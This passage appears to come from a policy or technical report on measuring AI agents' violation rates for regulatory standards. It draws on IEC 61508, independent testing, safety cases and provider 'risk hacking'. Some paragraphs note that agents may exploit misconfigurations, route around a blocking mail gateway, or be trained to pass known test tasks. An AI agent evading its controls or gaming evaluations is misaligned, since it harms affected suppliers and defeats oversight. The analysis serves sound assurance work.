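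Engineers reason in a similar way under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems. Suppose the pressure in a boiler reaches a dangerous level once a year, and the owner tolerates one explosion in 2,000 years. An automatic shutdown valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times that it has to act. The standard sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For each level, the last column of this table gives the number of trials without a failure that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a function meets the weakest requirement per demand:

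| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | About 30,000 |

The valve belongs in SIL 3. Rabanser and colleagues cite a figure of one in 100,000 for SIL 4, but that is the strict end of the band, and a function with a failure rate just under one in 10,000 would also qualify as SIL 4.

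A standards body can't simply apply these bands to agents, first because they rate a protective function rather than the machine that creates the danger. The invoice agent is like the boiler, and the check in the payment tool that rejects unapproved orders is like the valve. A band might suit that check quite well.

The units don't fit either. The probabilities per demand apply to functions that have to act at most once a year, and busier functions use the hourly rates. An agent handles thousands of tasks a year, so the hourly rates would apply, but an hour of its work might contain one invoice or 500. Even after a conversion to hours, showing that an agent meets the strictest level, a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, would take about 300 million hours without a failure.

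IEC 61508 also prescribes development methods for software rather than relying on a measured failure rate. These methods become more demanding at each higher safety integrity level. The standard's numerical limits apply to random hardware failures. It therefore offers no precedent for accepting an agent based on sampled runs alone.

Finally, unlike a boiler with a safety valve, an agent may look for ways around its controls. Under the American practices, operators should design controls on the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Tests with random faults could give a failure rate that is far too low for a control that an agent or a fraudster is probing.

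A standards body could still copy the practice of working backwards from tolerable harm and publishing a few classes instead of negotiating separately for each product. It would have to decide who chooses how much harm is tolerable. In the invoice example, the company chooses how many leaks to accept, but its suppliers suffer most of the damage. The European draft leaves the criteria to providers, so it does not resolve this conflict of interest.

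### Independent tests and secret tasks

A provider that designs, runs and scores its own test can favour its agent in many ways, even without meaning to. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American practices recommend working with independent external auditors and evaluators. That advice concerns control and monitoring, but a tester of violation rates needs the same independence. The tester should select the tasks and keep the logs, and its fee should not depend on the result.

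The judge should be independent too. For incident investigations, the practices recommend verifying key facts with people and cross-checking them with models from a different family than the model involved. A judge from the agent's own family may miss the same violations as the agent. For example, if both classify sharing a paraphrased price list as harmless, the leak won't be counted.

Developers who know the test tasks can train an agent to pass them. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed that uses "sequestered data", which it withholds from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Tasks are harder to keep secret when the agent uses a commercial model, because every test sends them to the provider's computers. Unless a contract prevents the provider from keeping them, the tester should treat each task as disclosed after its first use.

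Keeping tasks secret also prevents outsiders from checking whether the test was fair. The tester can compensate by publishing the operational profile, the wording of the requirements and a selection of retired tasks. An auditor can inspect the remaining tasks in confidence.

### Repeating a test after the model has gone

A second laboratory won't get exactly the same trajectories, so a protocol has to specify how close two results must be to count as consistent. Suppose the second laboratory repeats the sample test with 3,000 new invoices and finds 27 violating runs instead of 18. The difference of nine is about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily explain it. If the laboratory finds 45, the difference is 3.4 times its standard error, and the two tests probably differed in some important way.

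This check becomes impossible if the model provider withdraws the model or changes it under the same name. The American practices recommend preserving the model's weights, checkpoints and environments after an incident, to the extent that an investigation requires. A company that rents access to a model can't do this alone. It could require the provider to keep the tested version available until the result expires, or to deposit a copy with a trusted third party.

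If the model is no longer available, other researchers can still judge the stored trajectories again. This can expose the judge's errors, but it can't show whether the tester sampled the runs fairly or discarded some of them. A protocol should therefore treat a result that nobody can rerun as weaker evidence, and should not let a company apply it to the replacement model.

### The rate within a wider safety argument

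The sample test can't show that leaks occur in fewer than one invoice in 60,000, because that would take about 180,000 runs without a leak. Another way to support the claim is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Suppose the company adds a mail gateway that blocks messages containing another supplier's data. The upper bound on the agent's leak rate is about 64 times the permitted rate, so the gateway may miss at most one leak in 64. If the gateway caught all of about 190 planted leaks, that would show this with 95 per cent confidence. Together, the 3,000 runs and the 190 planted leaks would show with at least 90 per cent confidence that the leak rate is within the permitted rate, because each bound has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong.

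The saving depends on two assumptions that neither test checks. The first is that the planted leaks are at least as hard to catch as the agent's own, which can't be compared directly because the agent produced no leaks in 3,000 runs. The second is that the agent won't find another route when the gateway blocks an email, such as pasting the prices into a supplier's website. The company could support the first assumption by testing the gateway on leaks from an altered version of the agent that leaks more often, and the second by restricting the agent's access to websites.

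To support the argument, the company also has to show that its requirements cover the main hazards, that the test resembles real use, and that someone will notice and respond if the rate rises. The quality management system under Article 17 could require staff to do this work and keep the records, but a well-documented process doesn't show that the rate is low.

### Could providers choose flattering definitions?

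The choice of confidence bound gives providers another opportunity for the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe. A cautious assessor uses the upper bound, but a provider that wants to avoid regulation could argue for the lower one, which is also valid. With 18 violating runs in 3,000, the 95 per cent lower bound is about 0.4 per cent and the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.9 per cent, before any allowance for the judge's misses.

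A protocol that accepts only the upper bound would also remove the incentive to collect little data. The estimate is zero after either 30 or 3,000 runs without a violation, but the upper bound is 9.5 per cent after 30 runs and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. The provider would have to do more runs to reduce the upper bound.

Providers could still repeat a test until they get a good result. To prevent this, the protocol can require them to register every plan before testing and publish the result of every registered test. A regulator could also compare the reported rate with logs from real use. If the report gives a rate of at most 0.95 per cent of invoices with violations, but 3 per cent of the invoices in the logs have them, either the test was misleading or something has changed since.

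Statistical rules are less effective against a biased definition. If a provider persuades the committee that only attachments can leak data, even laboratories that apply the definition honestly will not count leaks in the text of emails. The best protection is to publish the drafts, the experts' affiliations and the reasons for each definition, so that suppliers and other affected people can object before the committee adopts the standard.

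### Would testing favour large companies?

Gasiola and colleagues point out that small and medium-sized companies would find it especially hard to afford measuring probabilities. At 20 cents a run, the 3,000 runs in the sample report would cost 600 euros, but the 180,000 runs for the leak limit would cost 36,000 euros for each version of the agent. Paying people to read flagged runs and write realistic tasks would cost more.

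The testing cost for small companies depends on how the standard expresses the limit. If every company must show a leak rate below one in 60,000, a company with 2,400 invoices a year pays the same 36,000 euros as our company, which is 15 euros per invoice instead of 1.50. If every company is instead allowed one harmful leak in ten years, the smaller company only needs to show a rate below one in 6,000. Its test would cost 3,600 euros, or 1.50 euros per invoice.

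The second rule is fairer to small companies but worse for their suppliers. Ten small companies that together process 24,000 invoices could cause one harmful leak a year between them, ten times as many as one large company processing the same number.

Sharing the testing is a better solution. Many companies buy the same agent, so its provider could pay for one large test. Each buyer could test only what differs in its own setup, such as its payment tool and permissions. A trade association or public laboratory could maintain the simulated mailbox and bank. Large providers would still find it easier to pay for frequent retests, so shared facilities would reduce their advantage but not remove it.

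### Would a number give false comfort?

A manager who reads "0 leaks in 3,000 runs" may conclude that the agent doesn't leak. To guard against this, the sample report prints the upper bound, the limit and the verdict "not shown" in the same row. It could also give the upper bound as two leaks a month, which is harder to misread than 0.11 per cent.

Better wording won't prevent every misuse. A buyer may copy the smallest number into a sales presentation, or take a rate measured without attackers as evidence of security against fraud. A standard could forbid providers from quoting a rate without its bound, horizon and operational profile, but this would be difficult to enforce. Replacing the number with a rating of "low risk" would not solve the problem, because the rating can be just as reassuring.

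A limit may also become a target, because a provider whose agent meets the 1 per cent limit for late replies has less reason to improve it, even if a cheap change would halve the rate. The limit should therefore be a minimum condition for deployment. For high-risk systems, Article 9 already requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they identify as far as technically feasible. A provider that meets the limit would therefore still have to make the cheap change if late replies threatened anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.
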